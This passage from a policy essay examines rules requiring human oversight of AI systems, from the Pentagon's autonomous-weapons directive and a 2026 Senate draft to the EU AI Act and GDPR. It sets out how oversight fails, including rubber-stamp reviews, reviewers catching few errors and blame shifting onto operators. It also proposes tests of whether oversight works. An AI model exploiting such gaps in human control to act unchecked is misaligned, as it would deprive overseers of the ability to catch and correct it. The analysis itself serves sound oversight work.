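According to DiNapoli, a 2024 White House framework barred agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from the same critical actions. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the national security memorandum on AI that went with the framework, along with "associated guidance". That guidance appears to include the framework, but the rescission did not by itself withdraw the promise in the Nuclear Posture Review.

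### The argument over new rules in 2026

NSPM-11 also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum does not use the word "loop". It requires AI systems to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Both an operator with a stop button and an analyst who reads the results the next morning and changes the software have this ability.

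The order set off a dispute about what the new directive should contain. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

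CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would extend the definition from the drone or missile to the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Suppose software proposes 100 targets and an officer approves each after a few seconds. If the definition covers only the weapon, the missiles that hit those targets could count as semi-autonomous because a human operator formally selected each one, even though the software did nearly all of the selecting.

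Meanwhile, the Pentagon was arguing with its suppliers about who sets the limits on how their AI models are used. In February and March 2026, it took coercive measures against Anthropic after the company refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A supplier that instead relies on Pentagon policy for its safeguards risks having the Pentagon rewrite that policy.

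Congress could make the rules harder to change. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds that systems must:

- allow human operators to supervise them and give them adequate monitoring data
- include ways to intervene or end an operation, and a fail-safe for manual control
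- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

NOTUS reports that the bill doesn't detail what human judgment would look like, while the Arms Control Association describes it as an attempt to do so. Both descriptions are fair, because the draft specifies the equipment a supervisor needs, including a switch, but not when a person must make a decision or how much time they must have. The records it calls for would at least help investigators work out why a weapon selected a target.

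The draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This wording is clearer than "in the loop" but covers less than the Nuclear Posture Review, since AI could still assess the warning that leads to the decision. The committee left out a separate ban, proposed by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

The table compares what the main texts require:

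| Text | Which person? | When do they act? | What power do they need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on "in the loop" | Not specified | In any decision cycle | To intervene |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A competent overseer | While the system is in use | To override outputs and stop the system |
| AI Act's rule on biometric matches | Two competent people | Before anyone acts on a match | To confirm the match or refuse to |
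| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone able to change the decision | Before the decision, or afterwards under some exceptions | To change the decision |
| Singapore's framework for agents | An approver the organisation chooses | Before high-stakes or irreversible actions | To approve or refuse |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Commanders and operators | Not fixed, but can be before launch | To exercise "appropriate" judgment |
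| Nuclear Posture Review (2022) | Not specified | During critical steps before and after the president's decision | Not specified |

### When the rule is part of the problem

Legal scholars have argued that rules on human involvement can make matters worse. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and found that people generally can't provide the oversight they require, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's errors. By relying on this oversight, the policies legitimise the use of faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them.

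Suppose a government office is considering software that wrongly rejects 10% of benefit claims. Officials might decide not to use it if there were no oversight rule, but with a rule they can argue that caseworkers will catch the mistakes. If the caseworkers catch 14% of them, about the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers stopped dangerous commands, the office still wrongly rejects 8.6% of claims. The rule slightly reduces the errors, but it may also be the reason the office bought the software.

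The caseworkers may then take the blame for the remaining errors. Green would instead require the agency, before using an algorithm, to justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and give the public a chance to review its case. These requirements are demanding, but the whole arrangement depends on the oversight working.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) focus on the person's purpose. They criticise what they call the "slap a human in it" approach, and DiNapoli quotes their list of nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind. A person might correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons for decisions, protect the dignity of the people affected, or accept liability. They might also stand in for other people and their values, slow the process down, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or connect the system to its users.

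These roles need different people and different designs. A refund clerk who has to catch errors needs time and access to the original complaint, while one who is there to treat upset customers with dignity needs to talk to them and may never see the software's calculations. If a law requires "a human" without specifying which purpose the human serves, the company can satisfy it with whichever clerk costs least, and nobody can tell whether the clerk has succeeded.

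Focusing on the person at the controls can also protect the designers of those controls from blame. DiNapoli gives the example of the USS John S. McCain, a destroyer that hit an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew and later charged the captain with homicide. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's mistakes more likely. Because the crew were in the loop, it was easier to overlook the people who had designed and installed the system.

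If a rule applies only to fully automated decisions, a company can avoid it by adding a person. Suppose the refund company makes 10,000 credit decisions a day and pays its clerks £12 an hour. A five-minute review of each decision would cost £10,000 a day, while a five-second glance at each would cost about £167. If both count as human involvement, the company saves more than £9,800 a day by choosing the glance.

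It is hard to know how often companies do this. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools, but only if the tools substantially assist or replace human discretion. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools or may have ignored the law. But employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so one that says its recruiters make the final choice can publish nothing, and outsiders cannot check whether its claim is true.

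The UK's word "meaningful" and the Court of Justice's phrase "draws strongly" are meant to remove this incentive. If a regulator investigates, the five-second glance should fail both tests. But a customer can't rely on either test without first finding out that the clerk only glanced.

### The case for flexible wording

Vague wording can be deliberate and sensible. According to a 2018 US government white paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, "appropriate" is a flexible term because no single level of human judgment suits every situation. The appropriate level can vary between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

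Missile defence is the clearest example of a case where an operator may not have time to approve every shot. If ten missiles reach a ship within 30 seconds and each approval takes five seconds, the operator can approve only six shots. A law that required approval for every shot would prevent the ship from firing at the other four missiles. For a planned strike on a building, the same law might delay the strike by an hour and save the people inside.

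A stricter phrase also doesn't guarantee better judgment. DiNapoli describes C-RAM, an Army system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. An operator authorises it to fire but has very little time to decide, and a former operator says this approaches the limit of human reaction times. A rule requiring a human in the loop would allow this arrangement, even though the operator may have little chance to use their judgment, as was also the case with the Patriot's automatic mode.

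Flexible wording also lasts longer. The Pentagon's 2012 phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" predates the language models that now help identify targets, but it still applied to them in 2026. A rule that specified a particular button or delay would have needed several revisions by then.

The main objection, from Human Rights Watch (2023), is that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level is or who decides. The senior reviews partly address this objection, since named officials must approve most new autonomous weapons. But the reviews don't cover the exempt systems, and outsiders can't easily tell what standard the officials applied.

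DiNapoli and Horowitz both want to abandon the language of loops but disagree about what should replace it. DiNapoli prefers "meaningful human control", which people could establish in different ways at different stages, including design and testing. Horowitz reports that the US government has consistently opposed this phrase because it implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive. The British military uses another phrase, "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Officers from allied countries could agree that a weapon needs human involvement but disagree about whether its operator must be able to call it back.

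All of these phrases depend on an adjective that someone has to interpret. That is tolerable if the interpretation is public and open to challenge, as when a court decides whether a bank "draws strongly" on a score, but much less reassuring if the organisation using the system interprets the word in private. A law could let the organisation choose between a gate and a switch, but require it to record which one it chose and why, name the people responsible, and report how many planted mistakes they caught.
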